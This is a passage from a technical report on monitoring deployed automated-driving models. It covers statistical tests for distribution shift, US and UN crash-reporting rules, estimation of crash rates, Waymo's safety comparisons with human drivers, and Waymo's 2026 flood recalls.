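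The test assumes that the images are independent of one another. A thousand frames from one drive through a tunnel are not, because they show only a few separate scenes, and the test may wrongly indicate a change across the fleet. The test also assumes that a change affects the classifier's outputs. It may miss a new kind of object that produces the same outputs as a familiar one, as with the dogs that a network could not distinguish from cats.

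A large fleet also produces so much data that trivial differences become statistically significant. With a million images in each sample, the limit in the example falls to about 0.0025, or a quarter of a percentage point. The test detected a difference even between the standard training and test sets of a well-known collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right, but this did not harm the classifier's performance.

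To check whether a change in the images was harmful, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell recent images from reference ones. They then measured the original model's accuracy on the images this classifier most confidently identified as recent. This requires correct labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the sample.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

Fleet data arrive all the time, and testing them repeatedly increases the chance of a false alarm. If an analyst runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on fresh data every day, the chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks is 51%. A sequential test adds up the evidence as it arrives and limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run.

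Suppose an on-board monitor normally raises an alarm on 2% of inputs, and engineers fear that the rate has risen to 4%. The evidence for a change starts at 1. After each input, the test divides the probability of the outcome (alarm or no alarm) at the 4% rate by its probability at the 2% rate, then multiplies the evidence by the result. An alarm therefore doubles the evidence (0.04 / 0.02), and an input without an alarm multiplies it by about 0.98 (0.96 / 0.98). The test signals a change when the evidence reaches 20.

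If the rate is still normal, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96 / 0.98) = 1

The evidence then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with €1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching €20, however long the game lasts. The test therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false signal, even if analysts check the result after every input.

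Logarithms show how quickly it detects a real change, because they turn multiplication into addition. An alarm adds 0.693 to the logarithm of the evidence, and a quiet input subtracts 0.0206. At an alarm rate of 4%, the average gain per input is

0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 ≈ 0.0079

The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so the test needs roughly 380 inputs, of which about 15 raise an alarm.

Smaller increases take much longer to detect. If the true rate is 3%, the evidence grows only a tenth as fast on average, and the test needs almost 4,000 inputs. Below about 2.9%, the evidence shrinks on average and the test may never signal, even if alarms have become 40% more common.

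A late change also takes longer to detect. After 1,000 normal inputs, the evidence has typically fallen to about 0.002, and once the rate doubles, it takes about 800 inputs to return to 1. CUSUM, a common remedy, resets the evidence to 1 whenever it falls lower. The test will eventually give a false signal, so engineers choose the threshold by how often they can tolerate one. A threshold of 10,000 guarantees an average of at least 10,000 inputs between false signals, and the test then detects a doubling in about 1,200 inputs.

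These calculations assume that inputs are independent, but false alarms tend to persist from frame to frame. Five in a row multiply the evidence by 32. Counting trips with at least one alarm, instead of individual alarm frames, removes most of this problem.

If correct answers are available, a sequential test can track the model's errors instead of its alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed such a test in 2022, and Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. The test computes an upper bound on the error rate before release and a lower bound on the average error rate since then, and signals when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than a set tolerance. The bounds remain valid under continuous checking and for any kind of shift. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted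 Risk Monitoring* (2026) notes that the method also covers labels that arrive late. But the labelled inputs must be representative. If engineers label only the recordings that triggers selected, the test can signal a rise in errors caused entirely by the selection.

### Estimating accuracy without ground truth

Ground truth is often missing in operation, so monitoring systems use changes in the inputs or predictions as a stand-in for performance (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, 2025). To estimate accuracy from these changes, engineers have to assume something about how the model fails.

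The simplest estimate of accuracy is the classifier's average confidence. If its answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and the same holds at every other level, average confidence equals accuracy. A fall from 97% to 93% would mean accuracy has dropped by four percentage points. The estimate fails when new conditions produce confident mistakes, because accuracy falls while confidence stays high.

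Another approach assumes that only the mix of classes has changed, and that each class looks the same as before. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) builds a sequential test on this assumption. Suppose a model detects pedestrians in 90% of the images that contain them and falsely reports them in 5% of the images that don't. When 10% of images contain pedestrians, the model reports them in 13.5% of images and its accuracy is 94.5%. If its reports rise to 22% of images, then under this assumption 20% of images now contain pedestrians and accuracy has barely changed, at 94%. But a dirty lens could also raise reports to 22%, by increasing the false report rate from 5% to 14.4% while pedestrians remain in 10% of images. Accuracy would then be 86%.

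Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict how large the first model's errors will be. This error estimator can be fairly inaccurate, because it only has to separate large errors from small ones. Suppose that on labelled data it correctly flags 7% of inputs as large errors and wrongly flags another 1.5%. In use, it flags 14%. The method subtracts the 1.5 points for false flags, leaving 12.5%, and signals a change if that exceeds 7% by more than chance would explain.

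This assumes that false flags do not become more common in use. If the extra flags all come from harmless inputs that the estimator misclassifies as difficult, the signal is false. In the paper's experiments, the assumption held only about half the time, although false flags often rose by less than one percentage point when it failed.

A few true labels can replace such assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues use another model as a judge to label many inputs, then correct its bias using a small sample with true labels. Suppose the judge flags errors in 6% of 1,500 unlabelled inputs. On 100 labelled inputs, it flags errors in 7%, but the true error rate is 10%. The corrected estimate is 6 + (10 − 7) = 9%. The full method also adjusts how much weight to give the judge. A poor judge does not bias the result, but the labelled inputs have to come from the same source as the unlabelled ones.

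Other methods check how easily versions of a model can be made to disagree. Detectron trains a new model to match the original on its training data and disagree with it on recent inputs. If the new model can disagree much more often on recent inputs than on familiar ones, the original's answers to the recent inputs are probably less reliable. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, which avoids this retraining. D3M draws many variants of the network's last layer, finds the one that disagrees most with the average prediction, and compares that variant's disagreement rate with rates recorded on familiar data.

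These methods assume that disagreement between models indicates error. Amoukou and colleagues give a counterexample in which the original model classifies every input correctly, even after the inputs move to a region that the training data did not cover. Another model can fit the training data equally well but disagree with the original in the new region, so the test falsely signals a harmful shift.

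### How often a detected change is harmful

A large change can be harmless, and a smaller one can do harm. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, express the reason in a formula:

change in error rate = average of (r − 1) · e

The average is over familiar inputs, r is how many times as common an input has become, and e is 1 if the model errs on that input and 0 otherwise. Inputs that the model gets right contribute nothing, however much their frequency changes.

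Suppose a model errs on 1% of images, both on motorways and on other roads. If the share of motorway driving rises from 50% to 90%, a two-sample test will easily detect the change, but the error rate will still be 1%. By contrast, the smaller rise in dusk driving in the earlier example nearly doubled the error rate, because the model erred ten times as often at dusk. The formula does not apply to inputs that could never have occurred before, such as a new type of vehicle.

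In their main experiment, Amoukou and colleagues generated 7,273 shifts in four datasets by removing groups of examples from the training data and reintroducing them during use. Most of the shifts did no detectable harm. Even tests with access to the true errors detected a rise in the share of large errors in only 41% of them, and a rise in the average error in only 17%. A method that used an error estimator instead of labels detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false.

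The method was less sensitive to natural shifts. Amoukou and colleagues trained models on 2014 census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then tested each model on other US states and later years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 inputs after they began, and only 2% of its signals were false.

They also compared their method with Detectron on health-survey data. With batches of 2,000 inputs, Detectron caught 96% of harmful shifts and their method caught 40%, but 61% of Detectron's alarms were false, compared with 2% of theirs. Detectron also raised an alarm on 1,493 of 1,700 batches of 1,000 inputs that contained no shift. The comparison covered only one dataset. Detectron is poorly suited to continuous use because it retrains a model for every batch.

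D3M can work with very small samples, though not reliably. It detected a drop in accuracy from 50 inputs in 74% of tests on newly collected photographs and 99% of tests on tissue images from another hospital. On heart-disease records, its detection rate averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 33 points between runs. Its false-alarm rate on unchanged data was below 10%, and it raised few false alarms on hospital admissions over several years, where accuracy hardly changed.

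Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 15 existing detectors and their own method, CALD, on 14 shifts. The models were TabPFN and TabICL, which can classify the rows of a new table without further training. CALD briefly retrains the last part of such a model to change its answers on recent inputs while still classifying a set of familiar, labelled examples correctly. These two aims conflict when the recent inputs resemble the familiar ones, so if retraining achieves both unusually well, the recent inputs are probably different.

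Seven of the shifts lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, and the paper counts the other seven as harmless. Each test used 128 recent inputs, with thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate on unchanged data. The table gives averages, calculated from the paper's results, for CALD and five of the other detectors.

| Method | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
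| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| Top softmax probability | 95% | 55% |
| Two-sample test on classifier outputs | 88% | 53% |
| Two-sample test with a learned kernel | 94% | 83% |
| Nearest neighbour | 86% | 86% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 39% |

Nearest-neighbour distance raised alarms equally often whether or not the shift was harmful. CALD with TabICL offered the best balance, but its advantage over plain softmax probability was modest. The researchers also chose its learning rate using examples of the shifts, though they report that a fixed rate gave similar average results. On one income dataset, accuracy rose by 9.4 points, yet 12 of the 15 existing detectors raised an alarm every time.

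The line between harmful and harmless is somewhat arbitrary, since two of the "harmless" shifts lowered accuracy by 4.4 and 4.5 points. If only one shift in ten is harmful in practice, then at the best rates in the table, about one in five alarms would be for a harmful shift. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues conclude that no monitor that examines only a model's features can perfectly distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones.

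Tests that use some true labels give firmer guarantees but still detect changes late. In one experiment, Zhang, Cai and colleagues monitored a language model whose questions became harder at step 200. Each step included 1 labelled question and 15 unlabelled ones. The average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. The test that used only true labels signalled at about step 530, and the one that also used a judge signalled at about step 500. The judge's answers to thousands of unlabelled questions reduced the number of labels needed by about 30. In an image experiment, the delay fell from about 200 steps to 160, while a method with no labels never signalled. More accurate judges shortened the delay. These tests generally allowed up to a 25% chance of a false signal over the whole run, and a stricter limit would make them slower.

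None of these experiments used data from a vehicle fleet. *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) describes safety assessment of automated vehicles in use as still conceptual. The EU-funded project CERTAIN is designing a system for continuous monitoring and reporting.

### Rare hazards and steady averages

A test that tracks only the average error rate can miss a rare hazard, even with perfect labels. Suppose a model errs on 2% of inputs, mostly without consequence. A new kind of roadworks barrier then appears in 1 image in 100,000, and the model never detects it. The overall error rate rises from 2% to about 2.001%. Detecting that rise with 95% probability and a 5% chance of a false alarm would take about two billion labelled images. By then the fleet would have encountered the barrier about 20,000 times. An unrelated improvement,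 such as slightly fewer errors at dusk, could also cancel out the rise.

Averaging over all inputs since release also hides recent changes. If a model errs on 1% of its first million inputs and 2% of later ones, the running average takes another million inputs to reach 1.5%. A test that tolerates a rise of half a percentage point cannot correctly signal before then, even if every error is known. Averaging over a recent window reacts faster but leaves less data for each test.

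Testing each road, weather condition or software version separately makes a local problem easier to detect but creates more chances for a false alarm. To keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5% over 1,000 stretches of road, the sequential test described above would need a threshold of 20,000 on each stretch instead of 20. Detecting a doubled alarm rate would then take about 1,250 inputs from the affected stretch instead of 380. Separate tests also help only if the engineers have divided the data in a way that isolates the hazard. If the barrier can appear on any road, testing each road separately spreads the few cases across many tests.

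For severe hazards, investigating each event makes more sense than waiting for a rate to change. BMW's team investigates each minimal risk manoeuvre. Three recordings of cars driving towards the same kind of barrier would justify an investigation, even though they would not visibly change the fleet's average.

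## Road reports and the estimation of risk

A manufacturer can search its own logs for three cars that drove towards the same kind of barrier, but regulators and outside researchers usually have to rely on the events that companies must report by law. The reporting rules therefore largely determine which risks outsiders can estimate.

### The US crash-reporting order

In the United States, the main rule is a standing order issued in 2021 by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Its current terms, set out in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. The order currently binds 106 companies, according to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026). NHTSA names each company individually, and they include vehicle makers, developers of driving software and operators of driverless fleets.

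The order covers automated driving systems (ADS) and Level 2 systems. An ADS, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving, at least in some circumstances. A Level 2 system can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must stay fully attentive. A crash is reportable only if the system was engaged at some point from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash. A company therefore cannot omit a crash just because the system switched off shortly before impact.

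| Most serious result of the crash | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck, or an airbag deployed | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the ADS vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
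| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the ADS vehicle | No report | No report |

The five-day period starts when the company receives notice of the crash. A news story, a complaint or a lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company has not verified it. A robotaxi operator that monitors its cars constantly will hear of nearly every crash, but a carmaker whose vehicles send no data may hear of one only if somebody complains. A company with poor data can therefore appear safer than one with good data.

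NHTSA's 2025 amendment gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, because the agency's own follow-up often started several days later and most companies contacted it directly about noteworthy crashes anyway. NHTSA expects reports of about 5,425 ADS crashes and 3,704 Level 2 crashes a year. These totals do not show which technology is safer, because the reporting thresholds differ and the order does not require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drove.

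The amendment also makes it harder to follow trends. The previous version required a report of every ADS crash, however minor, so a drop in reports after June 2025 may only reflect the new threshold. Some minor injuries can now go unreported too. If another car bumps a robotaxi from behind, causes $500 of damage and leaves a passenger with a sore neck, the operator need not report it unless the passenger is taken to a hospital for treatment or the crash meets another of the five-day criteria. Companies with nothing to report no longer have to confirm this each month, so an outsider cannot tell whether a company had no crashes to report or failed to report them. NHTSA also notes that in older records, companies sometimes classified Level 2 systems as ADS and vice versa.

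Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the version of the automation system, the written account of the crash, and whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (ODD). If the ODD information is withheld, an outside analyst cannot tell whether the car crashed in conditions its automation was designed for.

### UN Regulation No. 185

UN Regulation No. 185 covers more than crashes, but it is not yet in force. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the text on 24 June 2026. Under the governing treaty, the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026), so it could take effect around the end of January 2027.

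The treaty's parties include the EU, Japan and South Korea. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is meant for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that it binds a country only once that country writes it into its own law. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) considers it almost certain that the United States will not do so. Both texts apply to systems that do all the driving within an ODD, but not to Level 2 systems. The UN regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs, an online database of vehicle regulations.

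The two texts share most of their technical content. Both require manufacturers to monitor their systems in use, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use the findings to update their hazard analysis. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two categories of reportable event, critical occurrences and significant occurrences. Manufacturers submit short-term reports on individual events as well as periodic reports, and an annex lists the events that belong in each. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, the list includes failures to meet the regulation's driving requirements. Manufacturers could therefore have to report that a car broke a traffic rule without hitting anything, which the US order would not cover.

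These reports matter more because the regulation sets few pass-or-fail tests for vehicles. It relies mainly on the manufacturer's safety management and safety argument, and on monitoring vehicles in use, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American group representing carmakers, objected to some of the thresholds in the January draft of the parallel global text. It argued that "medical attention" could include getting a bandage from a pharmacy, and that a minor knock to a sensor can leave an automated car needing a tow. The group wanted the thresholds to match those in the US order. That would resolve the first objection, since the US order requires transport to hospital, but not the second, because the US order also treats a tow-away as serious when the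 vehicle has an ADS.

Another dispute concerns collisions that the automated car did not cause. One proposal would remove "collision" from the guidance's examples of failures to meet the driving requirements, because some collisions are unavoidable or another driver's fault. Such crashes would still be reportable as critical occurrences, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*. Separating reporting from fault helps analysts estimate risk, because they can count all the crashes before debating blame. In spring 2026, SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed that a performance issue should count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supports that (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Such an analysis would have very little data for a hazard that has occurred only once.

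Governments were already proposing amendments in October 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The European Commission wants measurable criteria for each class of occurrence, including thresholds for the sudden change of speed in a crash. It also proposes a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, and explicit steps from a finding to a correction and a review of the vehicle's approval. The United Kingdom listed faults in the text, including a logically inconsistent definition of "critical occurrence", missing rows in the reporting templates and undefined units. Until these are fixed, two manufacturers could count the same event differently. Final drafts of the amendments are due by January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), so definitions may change after several years of data have accumulated.

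The Commission also wants manufacturers to track warning signs such as near misses, which give analysts more events to count than crashes alone. It tested possible measures on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of ordinary drivers. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and the time to collision with an AUROC of 0.832. However, these results come from human drivers. An automated car that keeps a safe distance from traffic may still fail to detect a pedestrian, and then it may not record a near miss either.

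### From counts to rates

Suppose a fleet reports 12 crashes with an airbag deployment in 40 million miles. The estimated rate is 12 / 40, or 0.30 per million miles. If crashes occur independently and at a constant rate λ, the number k in n miles follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−λn) · (λn)^k / k!

The lower end of the 95% interval is the crash rate at which 12 or more crashes would have a 2.5% chance of occurring, and the upper end is the rate at which 12 or fewer would have that chance. These rates correspond to expected counts of 6.2 and 21.0, or 0.16 and 0.52 crashes per million miles. The interval accounts only for chance, so if the company never heard about a fifth of its crashes, the whole interval is too low.

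When an event has never occurred, its estimated rate is zero, but it may still be possible. Setting the chance of seeing no events in n miles, e^(−λn), equal to 5% gives an upper bound on the rate of λ = 3.0 / n. This is the earlier road-testing formula solved for the rate instead of the distance. After 170 million miles without a particular type of event, the upper bound is about 1.8 events per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving a billion miles in a year would have about 18 such events on average.

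In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to road deaths. The American rate at the time was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years if they drove day and night at 25 mph. A fleet with 170 million miles and no deaths would fall short. A test designed to allow one death would need about 435 million miles.

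Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take far longer. The margin of error on a count of k events is roughly 1.96/√k as a share of the count, so a margin of 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many. A modern fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would cover 275 million miles in under three years but need about 85 years to cover 8.8 billion.

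### Severity and evidence from testing

Less serious crashes are more common, so analysts can estimate their rates sooner. To combine them with serious crashes in a single measure, analysts can multiply the number of crashes of each severity by a weight and add the results.

| Worst outcome | Crashes in 50 million miles | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 100 | 1 | 100 |
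| Minor injury | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| Serious injury | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| Death | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

The total is 600 points, or 12 per million miles. But a fleet with no deaths so far could still have a death rate that would average 3 deaths over this distance, which would add 3,000 points and make the total six times as large. The result therefore depends mostly on deaths, the outcome with the least data, and giving a death a different weight would change it again.

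Evidence from before release can narrow this uncertainty. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, an estimate based on earlier evidence, and updates it as new data arrive. For crash rates, a convenient prior treats the earlier evidence as a events in b miles of driving. After k events in n miles on the road, the updated estimate is

(a + k) / (b + n)

Suppose testing predicted 0.1 crashes per million miles, and the developers give this prediction the same weight as observing 2 crashes in 20 million miles. The fleet then has 12 crashes in 60 million miles. The updated estimate is (2 + 12) / (20 + 60), or 0.175 crashes per million miles, which lies between the prediction of 0.1 and the observed rate of 0.2.

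Averaging the crash rates from the tests and the road reports may be a mistake here. At the predicted rate, the fleet would have had about 6 crashes, and the chance of 12 or more would have been about 2%. The tests probably left something out. Clause 13 of ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to look for this kind of discrepancy, and they should find its cause before relying on a combined figure.

The weight given to testing matters even more for an event that has never occurred. If the tests count as 100 million miles without the event, the upper bound after 170 million road miles falls from 1.8 to 1.1 per 100 million. If they count as only 1 million miles, the bound barely changes. The road data cannot show which weight is right, because they contain no events to compare with the tests. The developers have to justify the weight by how closely the tests resembled real driving. Simulated miles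 may deserve little weight for hazards that the simulator's designers did not anticipate.

### Hazards that have not appeared yet

All these calculations require someone to name the type of event first. The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next event will be of a type nobody has recorded. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on codebreaking. The formula is

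chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ N₁ / N

where N is the number of events so far and N₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. If a fleet has logged 10,000 anomalies and 120 of them are of a type seen only once, about 1.2% of the anomalies that follow will be of a new type.

An analyst can see why by removing one anomaly from the log and checking whether its type appears among the rest. The type will be missing only if the removed anomaly was its sole example. Repeating this for every anomaly gives 120 "new" types in 10,000 attempts. The next real anomaly has about the same chance of being a new type, provided that it comes from the same source.

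If another 40 types appear exactly twice, the 95% interval for the estimate runs from about 0.9% to 1.5%. The same reasoning works for a subset of the log. If engineers judge that 6 of the 120 single cases were dangerous, about 0.06% of later anomalies will be dangerous and of a new type. With only 6 cases, though, the true figure could plausibly be a third of that or twice as high.

Several things can make the estimate wrong:

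- Conditions may change. A log from Phoenix in summer gives little idea of how many new types will appear in Boston in winter.
- The anomalies may not be independent. If 50 cars pass the same fallen tree, the log gains 50 entries but records only one event. This makes N too large and the estimate too low.
- The result depends on how finely engineers divide the types. If they log a deer, a goat and a horse separately, each may count as a type seen once. If they log them all as large animals, none does.
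- The log contains only events that set off a trigger, so a new kind of barrier that every trigger misses never enters the calculation.

The last problem is the most serious for safety because no change to the formula can correct it. A random sample of trips does not depend on triggers, but it will usually miss the rarest hazards.

The estimate also applies only to the near future. As a fleet records new types, fewer remain unrecorded, so the share of new types should fall if conditions stay the same. A rise from 1.2% to 3% would suggest that the cars have started to meet different conditions or that the logging rules have changed.

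### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and has published some of the most detailed comparisons between an automated fleet and human drivers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) took Waymo's crash data from the reports that NHTSA's order requires. The company supplied the mileage through January 2025. The human crash rates came from data for the same types of vehicle and road in the areas where Waymo operated.

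Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or death. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Those with an injury were 96% less common (95% interval 87% to 99%), and those with an airbag deployment were 91% less common (76% to 98%). Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 crash types studied.

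One objection to the study is that Waymo's own staff carried it out. This applies less to the crash counts than to the mileage, because the law requires companies to file the crash reports, and late or untruthful reports can lead to fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day. Anyone can also check the crash counts, but not the mileage, against NHTSA's public files.

Police records undercount crashes by human drivers because people do not report every crash. Suppose the records show 2 injury crashes per million miles, but a third of injury crashes go unreported. The true human rate is then 3 per million miles. If a fleet has 1 injury crash per million miles, its rate is 67% lower than the human rate with this correction, but only 50% lower without it. The correction matters less when the difference is large. For example, a 96% reduction with the correction would be 94% without it.

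Others object that the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars without modern safety features. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, addressed part of this objection by using insurance claims, which do not depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than human drivers in general. Compared with human drivers in recent car models, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. Old cars are therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the comparison still includes drunk and tired drivers.

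The UN regulation sets a higher standard by requiring an ADS to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the text does not define this driver in measurable terms. A fleet could beat the average driver and still fall short of a careful one, although reductions of around 90% make this less likely.

None of these comparisons shows whether the fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers. At the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 56.7 million miles would produce about 0.6 deaths, so zero deaths or one would be unsurprising whether the fleet was somewhat safer than human drivers or somewhat more dangerous. Even the results for serious injuries rest on few events. If human drivers would have had 13 serious crashes over some distance and a fleet had 2, the estimated reduction would be 85%, with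 a 95% interval from 44% to 98%.

The evidence for a reduction in injury crashes is strong. The differences are large, appear in both crash reports and insurance claims, and remain after plausible corrections. They apply only to the places, roads and software versions that produced the data.

### A safe average with a dangerous exception

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) that a better average safety record is not enough. A system can reduce total harm while shifting some of it onto particular groups, such as pedestrians, or while driving in ways that would be negligent for a human driver.

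An automated fleet can be safer than human drivers overall but much more dangerous in a rare situation. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and the fleet has 0.8. Over 50 million miles, the fleet has 40 such crashes instead of 200. Now suppose that 10 of the 40 involve a cable stretched across a road, which the cars encounter once every 100,000 miles. The fleet has encountered 500 of these cables and hit 1 in 50. If people hit only 1 in 10,000, the fleet is 200 times as likely as a person to hit the cable, even though it has one-fifth as many injury crashes overall.

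Both figures are correct. The average is relevant to whether the fleet should be allowed on the road at all. But whatever the average is, the company should respond to the cables with a repair or a restriction, because it now knows about a hazard that it can remove. Several robotaxi software recalls have involved recurring hazards like this.

Breaking the data down by crash type does not always reveal such a hazard. An analyst who files the cable crashes under "single vehicle" would mix them with every other case of a car hitting an object. Smaller groups also make differences harder to detect. If human drivers would have had 1 crash of some rare type and the fleet had 3, chance alone would produce a result at least that high about 8% of the time. That is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even though the fleet's true rate may be three times as high. A finding that no crash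 type was significantly worse is therefore good evidence about common types but weak evidence about rare ones.

Written accounts of individual crashes can fill some of this gap. Ten reports that all mention a cable would alert a reader long before a statistical test gave a clear result. NHTSA staff read the incoming reports to decide which crashes to investigate, and most reports take about 15 minutes to read. Outside researchers have less information when a company keeps part of the account confidential.

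### Software updates and old mileage

Companies change the software every few weeks or months, so a rate calculated over many years does not describe a single system. NHTSA cites over-the-air updates as one reason it needs monthly rather than quarterly reports on less serious ADS crashes.

Suppose a fleet has driven 170 million miles without a certain type of event, but only the last 10 million with the current software. If the update could have changed anything, only those 10 million miles count, and the upper bound rises from 1.8 to 30 per 100 million miles. An analyst can compromise by giving each old mile a weight w between 0 and 1:

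upper bound = 3.0 / (10 million + w × 160 million)

| Weight of an old mile | Miles that count | Upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 million | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 90 million | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 26 million | 11.5 |
| 0 | 10 million | 30 |

How much weight to give miles driven on earlier software depends on what changed. Those miles remain good evidence about how the car detects pedestrians on the open road if an update affects only parking, but they may be much weaker evidence if engineers have retrained the camera model. Engineers can replay old recordings through the new software and check where its outputs differ. As with shadow mode, however, a replay cannot show how other road users would have reacted to a car that behaved differently.

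Some newer systems use a single AI model for everything from perception to driving decisions. Retraining these end-to-end systems can alter behaviour engineers did not mean to change, so it is harder to justify giving a high weight to miles driven before the retraining. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed in October 2026 that the UN working group consider whether such systems need specific requirements. Japan was concerned that there is limited insight into the model's decisions, that results are hard to reproduce, and that the cause of an accident is difficult to find.

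After an update, the old record can also overstate the current system's risk. If the update corrects the fault with the cables, the 10 old crashes should not count fully against the new version. But the company needs evidence that the repair works. At the old failure rate of 1 in 50, the cars would have to pass about 150 cables without hitting one before chance became an unlikely explanation. The fleet meets a cable every 100,000 miles, so this would take about 15 million miles. If the next update arrives after 5 million miles, the company will have to rely on staged tests with real cables or argue that the later update did not affect the repair.

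New operating conditions also make old mileage less informative. Miles driven on city streets provide little evidence about safety on motorways, where speeds are higher and a stop in a traffic lane can be more dangerous than continuing. Analysts therefore need the mileage for each software version and type of road, as well as the number of crashes. NHTSA's order does not require companies to provide this mileage, and they can ask to keep the software version in each crash report confidential.

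## Case reports from robotaxi fleets

US law requires a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles to file a notice with NHTSA, called a recall, even if it has already repaired them all. For a robotaxi fleet, the remedy is usually a software update or a limit on where and when the cars may drive. The company also gives NHTSA a chronology of how it found the defect and what it did next.

Waymo filed at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026, and their chronologies offer a rare look at field monitoring in a driverless fleet. According to these chronologies, Waymo's Field Safety Committee can restrict driving or order an urgent software update, and its Safety Board decides on recalls.

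### Floods

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio.

Waymo tightened its limits the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. Four days later, the Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. All of them had the new limits by then, but Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it submitted the report, dated 6 May. Until the remedy was ready, a car that encountered deep water despite the limits could presumably still slow down and drive in.

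The limits failed a month later in Atlanta, where more than two inches of rain fell during the rush hour on 20 May and an empty Waymo car got stuck in the water. Fox 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before any of Waymo's own operational triggers took effect. Rachel Knudsen, a passenger in another car, said it got past one pool of water and then hit a second without slowing as much as she expected, according to The Washington Times (2026). Her car also got stuck when it tried to pull over into a flooded church car park.

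Waymo said that it had to recover only one vehicle and that the storm had "temporarily waylaid" a handful of others. The company suspended service in Atlanta and then, with more storms forecast, in four Texas cities. Service resumed before the end of May.

Weather limits can work only if the warning arrives before the flooding, and they cover only floods caused by weather. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked Waymo how a car would respond to a flood from a burst water main, and Waymo did not answer. In such a flood, the car would have to rely on its own sensors and software.

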